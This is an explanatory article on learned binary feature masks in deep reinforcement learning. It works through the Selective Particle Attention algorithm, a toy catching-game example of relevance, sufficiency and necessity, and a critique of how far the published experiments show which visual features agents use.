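# Learned binary feature masks as evidence of which visual features a deep reinforcement learning agent uses

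## What is a binary feature mask, and what could it show about an agent?

A binary feature mask assigns a 1 or a 0 to each feature that a neural network computes. A 1 keeps the feature and a 0 switches it off. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from rewards to play a game or steer a robot, an algorithm can search for a mask under which the agent does well. The features that this mask keeps are possible evidence of which parts of the picture the agent uses when it acts.

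### From pixels to an action

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a frame of a video game, and uses its policy to choose an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a state. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, so at γ = 0.99 a point that comes a hundred steps later is worth about 37 percent of a point now. The value function is the agent's prediction of the return from a given state. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) explains that "deep" refers to the use of neural networks to approximate the policy,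 the value function or both when there are too many states to list.

Agents that take images as input usually use a convolutional network. The network contains filters, which are small grids of learned weights. Each filter slides across the image and computes how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. The resulting numbers form a two-dimensional grid called a feature map, or channel, so a layer with C filters produces C maps. Filters in later layers work on earlier feature maps instead of pixels, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The part of the network that turns pixels into feature maps is called the encoder, and the layers after it compute the value and the action.

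An encoder can learn its features on a different task from the agent's. *Selective particle attention* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) gives a game-playing agent the 512 feature maps of VGG-16, a network already trained to classify photographs. There is no reason to expect the agent to need all 512 for a simple game, and there are 2⁵¹² possible masks over them, too many to try one by one.

### Switching maps off

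Masking multiplies every number in a feature map by that map's entry in the mask. An entry of 1 leaves the map unchanged, while an entry of 0 turns it into a grid of zeros whatever the image contains, so the layers that choose the action get no information about the scene from it. Those layers still receive the zeros, however, and may be unable to distinguish them from the map produced by a scene that lacks the pattern the map detects.

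Many systems use weights between 0 and 1 instead. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) calls this soft attention, as opposed to hard attention, which selects some parts and drops the rest. Hard selection is not differentiable, so ordinary gradient training cannot adjust it directly. Blakeman and Mareschal's method, Selective Particle Attention, combines elements of both. It holds many binary masks as rival guesses about which maps are useful, averages them, and scales the average to sum to one. For example, the guesses (1,0,1,0), (1,0,1,0) and (1,1,1,0) over four maps average to (1, 1/3, 1, 0), which scales to an attention vector of (3/7, 1/7, 3/7, 0). The second map gets 1/7 because one guess in three included it, which is different from the agent using it a little. A later layer can also make up for a small attention weight by learning a large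 weight of its own, but it cannot recover a map whose attention weight is zero.

A mask over feature maps selects which kinds of pattern to keep, and keeps them everywhere they occur in the image. A spatial mask instead blanks out the same regions of the image in every map. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, describe this as the difference between what to attend to and where to attend.

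How often a mask changes also affects what it can show about the agent. The squeeze-and-excitation block, which Guo and colleagues credit with starting channel attention, reduces each map to its average, passes the averages through two small layers, and outputs new soft weights for every image. In Blakeman and Mareschal's video game, the attention vector stayed fixed for 1,000 time steps at a time. A mask that stays fixed for a whole task describes the policy in general, while one that changes with the state describes a single decision, and the two can look different. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps, which mark the regions of one frame that affect the agent's output, on an agent that played Pong. As the ball approached, the saliency covered little besides the agent's own paddle. Just after a winning shot, it centred on the ball. A single mask for the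 whole game would have to keep the features for both the paddle and the ball.

### Why one would want to know

A high score does not show what an agent is responding to. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation above 99 percent between their vertical positions. An agent can therefore play well by tracking the opponent and largely ignoring the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, agents trained on the normal game fell to the level of random play. Importance maps did not expose this problem beforehand, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch.

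The team designed an agent that works from a list of objects instead of pixels, and could repair the fault in that agent by deleting the opponent from the list. This deletion amounts to setting a binary mask by hand. A mask learned from reward would be unlikely to remove the opponent, because the opponent's position is such a good predictor. The learned mask would instead help diagnose the fault, because an investigator would see that it kept the opponent.

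Agents have similar problems in games other than Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the games simpler, such as making the cars stand still in a road-crossing game. Every type of agent performed worse overall on the altered games than on the originals.

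Robot policies can also depend on backgrounds. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a policy that learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrations showed two methods equally often, but those of the horizontal pull more often had a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, making that book fall, and it succeeded only 44 percent of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84 percent. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) adds camera viewpoint and lighting to the incidental factors that robot policies may learn to depend on. Evidence that a policy depends on a background feature would let its designers catch the problem before it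 causes failures.

### Four claims about a catching agent

"The mask kept this feature" can mean several things, and an invented agent simple enough to work out by hand helps to distinguish them. Its game resembles one of Blakeman and Mareschal's, in which the agent slides a block along the bottom of the screen and earns points for catching objects of one shape. In the invented game, a round object and a square object fall together, and the block can reach only one in time. Catching the round one earns a point.

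The encoder produces four maps, one each for roundness, redness, paddle position and background texture. During training, every round shape is red, every square is blue, and the background never changes. The screen has twelve columns, shapes fall in the first ten, and the paddle covers its own column and one on either side. The encoder marks falling shapes two columns too far to the right.

Let c be the column that the redness map marks, p the column of the paddle, and b the strength of the background map, which is 1 in every training frame. An empty map reads as 0. The agent has learned to compute

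c − p − 2b

and to move right when the result is positive, left when it is negative, and not at all when it is zero. If a red circle falls in column 5, the redness map gives c = 7, and the paddle comes to rest where 7 − p − 2 = 0, which is column 5. This agent catches every circle without ever using roundness. A second agent might learn the same rule with a fallback, taking for c the larger of the readings from the redness and roundness maps. On the training game no observer could tell the two apart. The table gives the result of switching off one map at a time.

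| Map switched off | Information about the right move, in training | Agent that follows red | Agent with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundness | Yes, but redness duplicates it | No change | No change |
| Redness | Yes, but roundness duplicates it | Paddle runs to the left wall | No change |
| Paddle position | Yes, and no other map has it | Paddle runs to the right wall | Paddle runs to the right wall |
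| Background texture | None | Paddle stops two columns too far right and misses | Paddle stops two columns too far right and misses |

A feature is **relevant** to a task if it carries information about reward or the right action, whether or not the agent uses it. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, distinguished two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if knowing it changes the probabilities of the answer even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it adds no information when all the other features are known, but does when only some of them are. In their example, the answer is X₁ XOR X₂ (true when exactly one of the two is true), and another feature, X₄, is always the opposite of X₂. X₁ is strongly relevant, while X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other. In the catching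 game, paddle position is strongly relevant, roundness and redness are weakly relevant, and the unchanging background is irrelevant.

Roundness defines the reward, yet the first agent does not use it. Showing that the network represents roundness accurately would not show that the agent uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A separate classifier could still read tense off one network's internal representation with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing. Networks carry information that their task does not require, and an encoder borrowed from photograph classification presumably carries a great deal of it.

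A feature's relevance also depends on which situations are considered. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added a frame counter to a version of Pong with no randomness. Since every game from the same start can unfold identically, an agent could in principle play using only the counter. That strategy should fail if the game starts from a different position. Similarly, redness in the catching game is relevant only while the circles stay red.

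The kept features are **sufficient** as a set if the agent behaves as before when it receives only those features. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a formal version for any predictor f. With the features in a set S fixed at their actual values and the others drawn at random from a reference distribution, S is sufficient for an input x if the average output is within a small tolerance ε of the original output f(x).

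For the agent that follows red, the mask (0,1,1,1), with the maps in the order of the table, is sufficient. The mask (1,1,1,1) is trivially sufficient because it removes nothing, so a sufficient mask is informative only if it leaves something out. A sufficient mask also need not keep any relevant feature. An agent that never moves its paddle behaves the same with every map switched off, so the empty mask is sufficient for it.

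Confusion arises because a mask can be judged by whether the agent behaves as before or by whether an agent can score well with it. The mask (1,0,1,1) retains everything the catching task requires, so a new agent could learn to score perfectly with it, but the agent that follows red would run into the left wall. The best mask for a task also depends on the learner. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) describes a case with three yes-or-no features, where the answer is yes if the first two are both true or the third is true. All three features are relevant, but a learner that can only join conditions with "and" does best with the third alone. It then gets seven cases out of eight right, and adding either of the other features makes it worse.

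A feature is **necessary** if removing it changes the agent's behaviour. Paddle position is necessary for both agents but not sufficient, since a map of the paddle doesn't show where the circle is. For the agent with the fallback, the mask (1,0,1,1) is sufficient and includes roundness, but roundness is not necessary because the agent uses redness instead if roundness is removed. The mask (0,1,1,1), which keeps redness and drops roundness, is exactly as good. A search that returned one of these masks would have chosen between them arbitrarily, and a reader who concluded from the first that the agent goes by shape would miss that it can also use colour.

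The background map is necessary but not relevant. It never varies, so it carries no information about the right move, but the agent relies on it as a constant that corrects for the encoder's quirk. Kohavi and John describe the same possibility in a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold fixed at zero. A feature that always equals one is irrelevant by every definition they consider, yet the classifier may need it as a substitute for an adjustable threshold.

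Whether the background counts as necessary depends on how it is removed. Setting its map to zero makes the paddle miss every circle. Replacing it with the background map from another training frame, as the averaging in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* would do, changes nothing, because all the frames have the same background. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* also requires more than a change in behaviour. Without the feature set, the output must fall back to roughly its average over random inputs. A claim of necessity must therefore specify the replacement and the size of the effect, and so must any test by ablation (removing or replacing a feature inside the network).

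**Meaning** is the claim that a kept feature stands for something people can name. The four maps have names only because the example supplied them, whereas a real encoder's maps have index numbers. Suppose the map labelled "redness" responds to any bright surface, and the blue squares in this game happen to be dark. Every entry in the table stays the same, so the map is still relevant, the same masks are still sufficient, and the first agent still fails without it. But "the agent goes by redness" is now false, which will become apparent when the first bright yellow square falls. A map can also be easy to name but irrelevant. If colours were random and an agent had learned to follow roundness, a map that responded only to red would have no bearing on the task or the agent. Blakeman and Mareschal expected their attention vectors to become easier to interpret if the encoder supplied disentangled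 features, with colour in one and shape in another, but the VGG-16 maps they used were not guaranteed to be disentangled.

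## How does a particle filter learn a feature mask from reward?

Selective Particle Attention keeps 250 candidate masks and scores each one by how accurately the agent predicts its return using only the feature maps that the mask selects. Copies of more accurate masks tend to replace those that give large errors. The attention vector is the average of the resulting masks.

### Why the search avoids backpropagation

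The algorithm sits between two neural networks. The first is VGG-16, whose weights Blakeman and Mareschal keep frozen. They resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels and use the output of the last convolutional block, discarding the later layers that classified photographs. Five rounds of pooling each halve the height and width, so this output is 512 maps of 7 by 7 numbers. The attention vector scales these maps, and the resulting 25,088 numbers go to the second network, which learns from reward to estimate values and, in the video game, to choose actions.

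Networks usually learn attention weights through backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight in the network would alter the error, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Blakeman and Mareschal object that this is slow and inflexible. Because each adjustment is small, learning takes a lot of experience, and the result suits one task. If a different object starts to earn points, further training has to overwrite what the network learned. They wanted an agent that could switch from one set of features to another without warning, using only its rewards. Their method still uses backpropagation to train the second network, but not to find the mask.

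Research on human attention partly inspired this method. Radulescu, Niv and Daw (2019), in *A particle filtering account of selective attention during learning*, tracked the eye movements of 21 people trying to learn which of nine pictured features, the target, best predicted reward. Choosing the column that contained the target was rewarded 75 percent of the time, and choosing another column was rewarded 25 percent of the time. The researchers compared two models of where people looked. One gradually adjusted a weight for each feature. The other used a single guess about the target, which could change abruptly, in most cases with the help of a memory of the last few trials. The second model fitted every participant better. This supports hypothesis testing as an account of human attention, but searching nine features is far easier than searching 2⁵¹² masks, as the algorithm does.

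### The steps of one update

A particle filter estimates a hidden quantity from a series of observations. It keeps many guesses, called particles, and the share of particles with a given value approximates the probability that the value is correct. In Selective Particle Attention, the hidden quantity is the set of feature maps useful for the current task, and the observation is the return. Each particle is a binary mask with 512 entries.

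An update begins with the movement step, which replaces some of the masks with new ones. Let fₖ be the average of all the numbers in map k for the current image. The algorithm first converts these averages into shares of the total activation:

vₖ = fₖ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₅₁₂)

It then computes the probability that a new mask keeps map k:

pₖ = exp(τ₁vₖ) / exp(τ₁vₘₐₓ)

Here vₘₐₓ is the largest share, and τ₁ sets the strength of the step. The most active map gets a probability of 1 and the others get less. The algorithm draws each entry of the new mask separately, setting it to 1 with probability pₖ. This step does not use reward, and Blakeman and Mareschal call it bottom-up attention, by analogy with the way a conspicuous object catches a person's eye whatever the person is looking for.

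The pseudocode in *Understanding Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Machines* (Blakeman, 2021) replaces all 250 masks at the first update. This is necessary because the particles start as all zeros, and an all-zero mask cannot be scaled to sum to one. At each later update, each mask has a 1 percent chance of replacement, so an update brings in 2.5 new masks on average. A replaced particle receives an entirely new mask, and the algorithm has no step that changes a single entry of a good mask.

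Next comes the observation step, which the authors call top-down attention because it depends on the agent's current goal. The algorithm scales each mask to sum to one. For particle i, with entries xᵢₖ, this gives

Aᵢₖ = xᵢₖ / (xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + … + xᵢ₅₁₂)

A mask that keeps two maps therefore passes each of them at half strength, while one that keeps 400 passes each at 1/400. With the maps scaled in this way, the second network predicts a value V(s; Aᵢ) for the state s. The algorithm compares this prediction with the return R and turns the squared error into a weight:

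δᵢ = (R − V(s; Aᵢ))²

Lᵢ = exp(−τ₂(δᵢ − δₘᵢₙ))

Here δₘᵢₙ is the smallest error of any particle, so the most accurate mask has a weight of 1. The strength τ₂ determines how quickly weight falls as error increases. At the paper's setting of 10, an extra 0.07 of squared error halves a mask's weight. This is equivalent to assuming that returns are normally distributed around a good mask's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.22.

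However, the second network has been trained on maps scaled by the averaged attention vector, and individual masks can scale them quite differently. A mask's error therefore depends both on the information in its maps and on how well the network handles unfamiliar input. Masks close to the current average have an advantage because they give the network more familiar input.

In the resampling step, the algorithm divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get a probability:

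qᵢ = Lᵢ / (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₂₅₀)

It then draws 250 particles with these probabilities, putting each one back after it is drawn, so an accurate mask can appear many times in the new collection and an inaccurate one may not appear at all. Finally, the algorithm averages each entry over the new collection and scales the averages to sum to one:

x̄ₖ = (x₁ₖ + x₂ₖ + … + x₂₅₀ₖ) / 250

Aₖ = x̄ₖ / (x̄₁ + x̄₂ + … + x̄₅₁₂)

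The agent acts and learns with this attention vector until the next update.

### Settings for the two tasks

Blakeman and Mareschal tested the algorithm on a multiple-choice task and on the object collection game, the catching game that the four-map example resembles. In the multiple-choice task, the agent sees three photographs from different categories and earns a point if it picks the one from the currently rewarded category. The return is the reward on that trial, and the masks update after every trial. The movement step uses the activations from one of the three photographs, picked at random, while the observation step uses the photograph the agent chose. Training lasted 10,000 trials, so at 2.5 new masks per update, the filter tried about 25,000 masks.

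The game requires a series of decisions, and a point can arrive long after the moves that earned it. The second network is an advantage actor-critic, which has one output for the policy (the actor) and another for the value (the critic). Its training uses the critic's prediction to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. To estimate the return, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from as many as ten decisions and then adds the critic's prediction for the state that follows:

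R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ₊₁; A)

The target for scoring the masks is thus partly the network's own prediction, made with the current attention vector. If the agent earns no points during those decisions and the game continues, the target is entirely that prediction. Masks then score well for matching the agent's existing estimates, even if those estimates are wrong.

| Setting | Multiple-choice task | Object collection game |
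|---|---|---|
| Number of particles | 250 | 250 |
| Bottom-up strength, τ₁ | 10 | 1 |
| Top-down strength, τ₂ | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a particle gets a new mask | 1 at the first update, then 0.01 | 1 at the first update, then 0.01 |
| Time between mask updates | One trial | 1,000 training steps |
| Return | Reward on the trial | Up to ten rewards plus a predicted value, with γ = 0.99 |
| Output of the second network | Value of one photograph | Value and policy |
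| Exploration | Random choice with probability 0.2 | Bonus for varied actions, weighted 0.01 |
| Training of the second network | RMSProp, learning rate 0.00025 | Adam, learning rate 0.0001 |
| Input | Three photographs per trial | Every eighth frame |

The long interval between updates in the game gives the second network time to adjust. Each new attention vector changes that network's input, and its performance doesn't reflect how useful a set of features is until it has learned to use them. Blakeman and Mareschal compare this to a person who sticks with one hypothesis for a while before deciding whether to try another. They give the interval as 1,000 time steps, but the pseudocode in Blakeman's thesis counts training steps, each of which covers up to ten decisions. By that count, the attention vector could stay fixed for up to 10,000 decisions. The vector starts with equal weights on all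 512 maps and would also keep them for the first 1,000 training steps.

Each update relies on very little evidence, because the pseudocode averages each mask's squared error over only the states in the latest training step, at most ten consecutive states. If no object of the rewarded shape is falling during those states, the update contains little information about which maps help to recognise one.

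Blakeman and Mareschal report that an informal search over the number of particles, the two strengths and the update interval gave largely consistent results. Chen (2023) points out in *Open Problems and Modern Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the best number of particles remains unclear. More particles would cover more of the possible masks, but each distinct mask needs its own value prediction at every update. The computation needed falls as the filter settles, because identical masks share one prediction.

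### An update worked by hand

The catching game from the previous section has four maps: roundness, redness, paddle position and background texture, in that order. Suppose a red circle is falling, the agent then catches it, and the return is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only four particles, with invented value predictions and a top-down strength of 10.

| Maps kept | Mask | Predicted value | Squared error | Weight | Resampling probability |
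|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundness | (1,0,0,0) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.55 |
| Redness | (0,1,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.091 | 0.05 |
| Roundness and paddle position | (1,0,1,0) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.741 | 0.40 |
| Background texture | (0,0,0,1) | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.002 | 0.00 |

The weight for redness, for example, is exp(−10 × (0.25 − 0.01)), or 0.091. The four weights add up to 1.833, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the last column.

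Two of the masks keep roundness, so the expected share of new particles that keep it is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95. The expected shares for redness, paddle position and background are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.001. Dividing the four shares by their sum, about 1.40, gives an attention vector of roughly (0.68, 0.04, 0.29, 0.00). Before the update, when each mask had one particle, the vector was (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), so a single observed return raised the weight on roundness from 0.40 to about 0.68.

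A draw of four particles could not match these expected shares exactly. The most likely result is two copies of the roundness mask and two of the mask with roundness and paddle position, which gives the vector (2/3, 0, 1/3, 0). The redness mask has an 82 percent chance of vanishing in this draw. If 250 particles were spread evenly over the same four masks, the result would stay close to the expected vector, and redness would almost certainly survive the update.

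Repeated updates can turn a small difference in accuracy into a large difference in weight. The roundness mask has a squared error only 0.03 lower than the mask that also keeps paddle position. If the same errors recurred for ten updates and no new masks arrived, the roundness mask would have about 20 times as many copies as the other mask, and the weight on paddle position would fall from 0.29 to less than 0.05. A feature's low weight in the attention vector may therefore mean that masks containing it predict slightly but consistently worse.

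### Predicting value is different from choosing actions

In this example, the filter discards paddle position, which both versions of the catching agent need. But paddle position may add almost nothing to a prediction of the return. If the agent catches nearly every circle, a circle on the screen means a point is coming, wherever the paddle is.

The filter's error formula contains only the value prediction, so the policy output has no effect on a mask's score in the game. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of a representation that predicts value perfectly but lacks the information needed to pick the best action.

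The agent's mistakes provide some indirect correction. Once it loses track of its paddle and starts to miss circles, the distance between paddle and circle helps to predict whether a point will come, so masks that keep both maps gain an advantage. But by then such masks may have disappeared from the collection, in which case none will return until the movement step draws one. The problem is smaller in the multiple-choice task because, apart from its random choices, the agent picks the photograph with the highest predicted value, so a mask that predicts the value of all three photographs well also supports good choices.

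### New masks keep most of the maps

Blakeman and Mareschal describe the movement step as a prior over masks, "favouring hypotheses with relatively few features". A calculation from their equations suggests that it usually does the reverse. The formula for the probability of keeping map k can be rewritten as

pₖ = exp(−τ₁(vₘₐₓ − vₖ))

VGG-16's activations are never negative, so the smallest possible share vₖ is zero. Every map, even one that does not respond to the image, is therefore kept with probability at least exp(−τ₁vₘₐₓ).

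Suppose the most active map accounts for 5 percent of the total activation, about 26 times the average share. At the game's bottom-up strength of 1, the minimum probability of keeping a map is exp(−0.05), or about 0.95, so a new mask keeps at least 487 of the 512 maps on average. At the multiple-choice task's strength of 10, the minimum is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, and the average is at least 311 maps. A more dominant map would lower these figures. But no share can exceed 1, so at the game's strength the probability can't fall below exp(−1), or about 0.37, and a new mask would still keep about 189 maps on average at that limit.

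The paper's description fits a small set of features much better than a large one. If four maps had shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a strength of 10 would give probabilities of 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, and a typical new mask would keep one or two maps. With 512 maps, the average share is 0.002, so most maps' shares differ too little to affect the probabilities much. The description could also hold in the multiple-choice task if a few maps dominated. For example, a map with 30 percent of the activation would reduce an unresponsive map's probability to 0.05.

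Resampling only copies whole masks, so it cannot correct for dense proposals. When each map is kept with probability 0.95, nearly all new masks keep between 470 and 500 of the 512 maps, and rewards can only influence which few dozen are left out. The resulting attention vector would be close to equal weights on all maps. Blakeman and Mareschal measured a large advantage over equal weights in the game, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless activation there was far more concentrated than 5 percent or their program departed from the published equations.

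The movement step also favours the most active map, regardless of reward. That map always has a probability of 1, so all 250 masks include it after the first update, and resampling cannot remove a map that every mask contains. It can drop out only through later replacements, when a different map is the most active, and even then most new masks are likely to include it. (The four masks in the worked update have no map in common, so the movement step could not have drawn them all from one image.) In the catching game, the most active map is probably the one that responds to the background texture, which fills the screen, while a falling shape occupies only a small part of it. The background map could get as much weight as any other in the attention vector without helping to predict reward.

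## What did the learned masks show in the particle-filter experiments?

In both of Blakeman and Mareschal's tasks, agents with a learned attention vector earned more reward than agents that weighted all 512 maps equally. In the photograph task, the vector also changed when a different category began to earn points. The experiments show that the vector as a whole affected the agents' choices, but give little evidence about which individual maps mattered.

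### Choosing among photographs

The multiple-choice task uses photographs from *Caltech 101*, which has 101 categories of object with about 40 to 800 pictures each, and about 50 in most (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022). For each run, Blakeman and Mareschal drew three categories at random, such as motorbikes, butterflies and chairs. They randomly picked one of the three as the target, the category that earned points, and picked again after every 50 trials without any signal to the agent.

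Training lasted 200 of these blocks, followed by ten test blocks with new photographs from the same three categories. During the test blocks, the researchers froze the value network's weights, but the particle filter continued to update the attention vector. They repeated the experiment with 20 combinations of categories and five random seeds for each combination.

The baseline agent gave every map a fixed weight of 1/512. Selective Particle Attention earned more than this agent in all 20 combinations of categories, in both training and testing. With leopards, faces and soccer balls, it came close to an "ideal observer", which knows the category of each photograph and picks the category that last earned a point. Blakeman and Mareschal introduce these three categories as a random example, but the method did better in training on them than on any other combination.

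The ideal observer is a weaker benchmark than its name suggests. All the agents chose at random on one trial in five, so even an agent that has identified the target earns a point only about 87 percent of the time. When the target changes, the ideal observer keeps picking the old category until a random choice lands on the new one. This has a 1 in 15 chance of happening on each trial, so finding the new target takes 15 trials on average. An observer that dropped a category after one unrewarded choice would usually find the new target by the third trial.

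### A baseline that could not adapt

During the test, the equal-weights agent's network and attention vector were both fixed, and it had no memory of earlier trials, so past rewards could not affect its choices. If each category is equally likely to be the target, an agent like this earns a point on one trial in three on average, whichever photographs it prefers. That would hold even if its network could recognise every leopard, face and soccer ball perfectly, because it could not find out which category was currently the target.

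The order of the blocks can also change its score. In the test run shown in Blakeman's thesis, soccer balls were the target in five of the ten blocks, faces in three and leopards in two. An agent with a fixed preference for soccer balls would earn a point on about 47 percent of those trials, and one with a fixed preference for leopards on about 23 percent.

The baseline's failure in the test therefore does not show that the selected maps were the relevant ones, or that the other maps interfered. A fairer baseline would keep all the maps but receive a label for the current target. The training comparison is less one-sided, because the equal-weights agent could retrain its network. But it had to retrain after almost every change of target, so its low training score mainly shows how slowly it switched targets.

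Freezing the weights provides good evidence about Selective Particle Attention itself, because only the collection of masks, and the attention vector computed from it, could change during the test. If the agent switched from picking leopards to picking soccer balls, the new vector must have caused the switch, apart from any effect of the agent's random choices. The policy therefore depended causally on the vector.

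A map with a high weight in a soccer-ball block does not necessarily detect soccer balls, because the value network trained alongside the filter and may have learned to use the attention vector as a label for the current target. For example, a map that is equally active in every photograph cannot distinguish the categories, but the signal the network receives from it is proportional to its attention weight. The network could learn to give soccer balls a high value when that signal is strong and leopards a high value when it is weak. Masks that kept the map would then predict reward better in soccer-ball blocks.

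Blakeman and Mareschal did not test for this, but it is consistent with their explanation of why the method works. They propose that attending to different features makes the network learn separate sub-networks, which the agent can then switch between.

### Different vectors for the same target

Blakeman and Mareschal plot the attention vector over one test run with leopards, faces and soccer balls. It changes reliably when the target changes, but it is not the same each time a category returns. They suggest two reasons. The first few photographs differ from block to block, and the filter is biased towards maps that are active in them. The previous target may also still influence the filter. If soccer balls were the last target, for example, the filter may favour maps that respond to round shapes when faces become the target.

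The algorithm makes both explanations plausible. Each trial adds very few new masks, so a block begins with masks that the filter selected almost entirely for the previous target. A few masks drawn from the early photographs can then spread quickly through copying.

In his thesis, Blakeman adds that the value network changes as other categories become the target, so the best mask for a category changes too. This could explain differences between training blocks, but not differences within the test run, when the network was frozen.

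The masks may also differ because some maps are redundant. If several maps respond to spots, two masks can keep different maps and predict the value of a leopard photograph equally well, just as redness could replace roundness in the catching game. In the illustrated run, the random draw twice picked the same target for two blocks in a row. The task did not change at those points, so any difference between the vectors of the two blocks would come from the filter and its sample of photographs. Comparing these vectors would be a way to measure how much of the variation is chance, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports this comparison.

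Because of this variation, the vector from a single block is weak evidence of what the agent needs to recognise a category. A map that gained weight in every leopard block and lost it whenever the target was something else would be a better candidate for a feature the agent needs to recognise leopards. Blakeman and Mareschal do not say how many maps did this.

### Why some categories were harder

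The method did worst in training on cups, chandeliers and cellphones. To find out why, Blakeman and Mareschal averaged each map's activity over the photographs in each category and compared this combination with an easy one, leopards, faces and soccer balls. Activity was more even across the maps in the hard combination than in the easy one, where a few maps were far more active than the rest. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that a few dominant maps give the filter better initial guesses.

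They also treated each category's 512 averages as a point in space and measured the distances between the points. The mean distance in the easy combination was nearly double that in the hard one, which suggests that the easy categories were easier to tell apart.

Under the equations, a new mask always keeps the most active map. If all 512 maps were equally active, the mask would keep them all, and the agent would be identical to the equal-weights baseline. Cups and chandeliers may therefore have been hard because they activated the maps too evenly, which left the filter with masks too similar to select between, even if VGG-16 has maps that distinguish these objects well.

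The two measurements are also hard to separate, because a few very active maps can produce large distances on their own. The analysis covers only the best and worst of the 20 combinations. Testing whether distance or uneven activity predicted the score across all 20 would be more informative.

### Catching objects

In the object collection game, an object appears every second and an episode lasts 60 seconds. Agents trained for 2,000 episodes, with five random seeds for each method. In one version, objects of a single shape earned a point whatever their colour, and the rewarded shape changed after 1,000 episodes. In the other, all the objects looked the same and all earned a point, but their shape and colour changed after 1,000 episodes.

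Blakeman and Mareschal added two more comparisons. One agent used a random subset of the maps, fixed throughout a run. Another used self-attention, trained by backpropagation, to compute a weight for each map from the current image.

| Agent | First 1,000 episodes, with one rewarded shape | After the rewarded shape changed | After the objects' appearance changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Particle Attention | Improved within a handful of episodes | Fell markedly but stayed above the others and finished highest | Fell slightly and recovered quickly |
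| Random subset | Improved gradually after about 500 episodes, with large differences between seeds | Fell and recovered slowly | Fell and recovered slowly to an intermediate level |
| Self-attention | Improved gradually after about 500 episodes | Fell and recovered slowly | Fell further than the random subset and recovered slowly to an intermediate level |
| Equal weights | Showed little sign of learning | Showed no sign of learning | Fell to its starting level and recovered slowly to a low level |

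The random subsets are the most useful comparison for interpreting masks because they helped the agent even though they were chosen without regard to the task. An improvement over equal weights is therefore not evidence that a mask has found the relevant maps. Selective Particle Attention did better than the random subsets, which Blakeman and Mareschal take as evidence that it selects features in a targeted way.

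That is a reasonable reading, but the learned vectors could also differ from the random ones in other ways, such as how many maps they keep and how unevenly they weight them. A stricter control would shuffle a learned vector's weights among the maps. The weights themselves would be the same, so a drop in score would have to come from which maps received them.

The equal-weights agent also differs from an ordinary agent without a mask because it receives every map at 1/512 of its normal strength. A random subset of 256 maps would pass each one at 1/256. Some of the agent's difficulty may have come from this weak input rather than from the number of maps. Testing an agent that received all 512 maps at full strength would have helped separate the two explanations.

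Blakeman and Mareschal limit their conclusion about using all the features to cases where the agent has little experience. Agents can learn from a full set of frozen features if they train for long enough. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports expert play at Pong from agents that received all 3,136 outputs of a random, frozen encoder.

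The two accounts of the experiment also differ on how the baseline behaved. According to the thesis, the equal-weights agent continued to learn slowly after the objects' appearance changed, but the later paper reports that it fell back to its starting level.

The quick recovery of Selective Particle Attention does not show that it found new features. Chen finds the evidence for flexibility "less convincing" because the tasks before and after each change are so similar that the useful features may overlap. This objection is especially strong for the version in which every object earns a point, since the agent needs to locate the object but not identify its shape or colour. Any map that responds to both the old and the new objects would still work, so the attention vector might need little change. Blakeman and Mareschal attribute part of the recovery to knowledge that the second network kept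 from the first 1,000 episodes. They show no attention vectors from the game, so we cannot tell from its results whether the filter switched to different maps.

### What the selected maps respond to

Neither the paper nor the thesis identifies any of the attended maps, describes what any of them responds to, or reports an ablation of them. It is therefore unknown whether removing the attended maps would have changed the agent's choices more than removing other maps.

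The work was meant to make learning faster and more flexible, so these tests fell outside its purpose. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (2022), Blakeman and Mareschal did set out to explain what agents do, but they built the explanations from decisions stored in a memory rather than from attention vectors.

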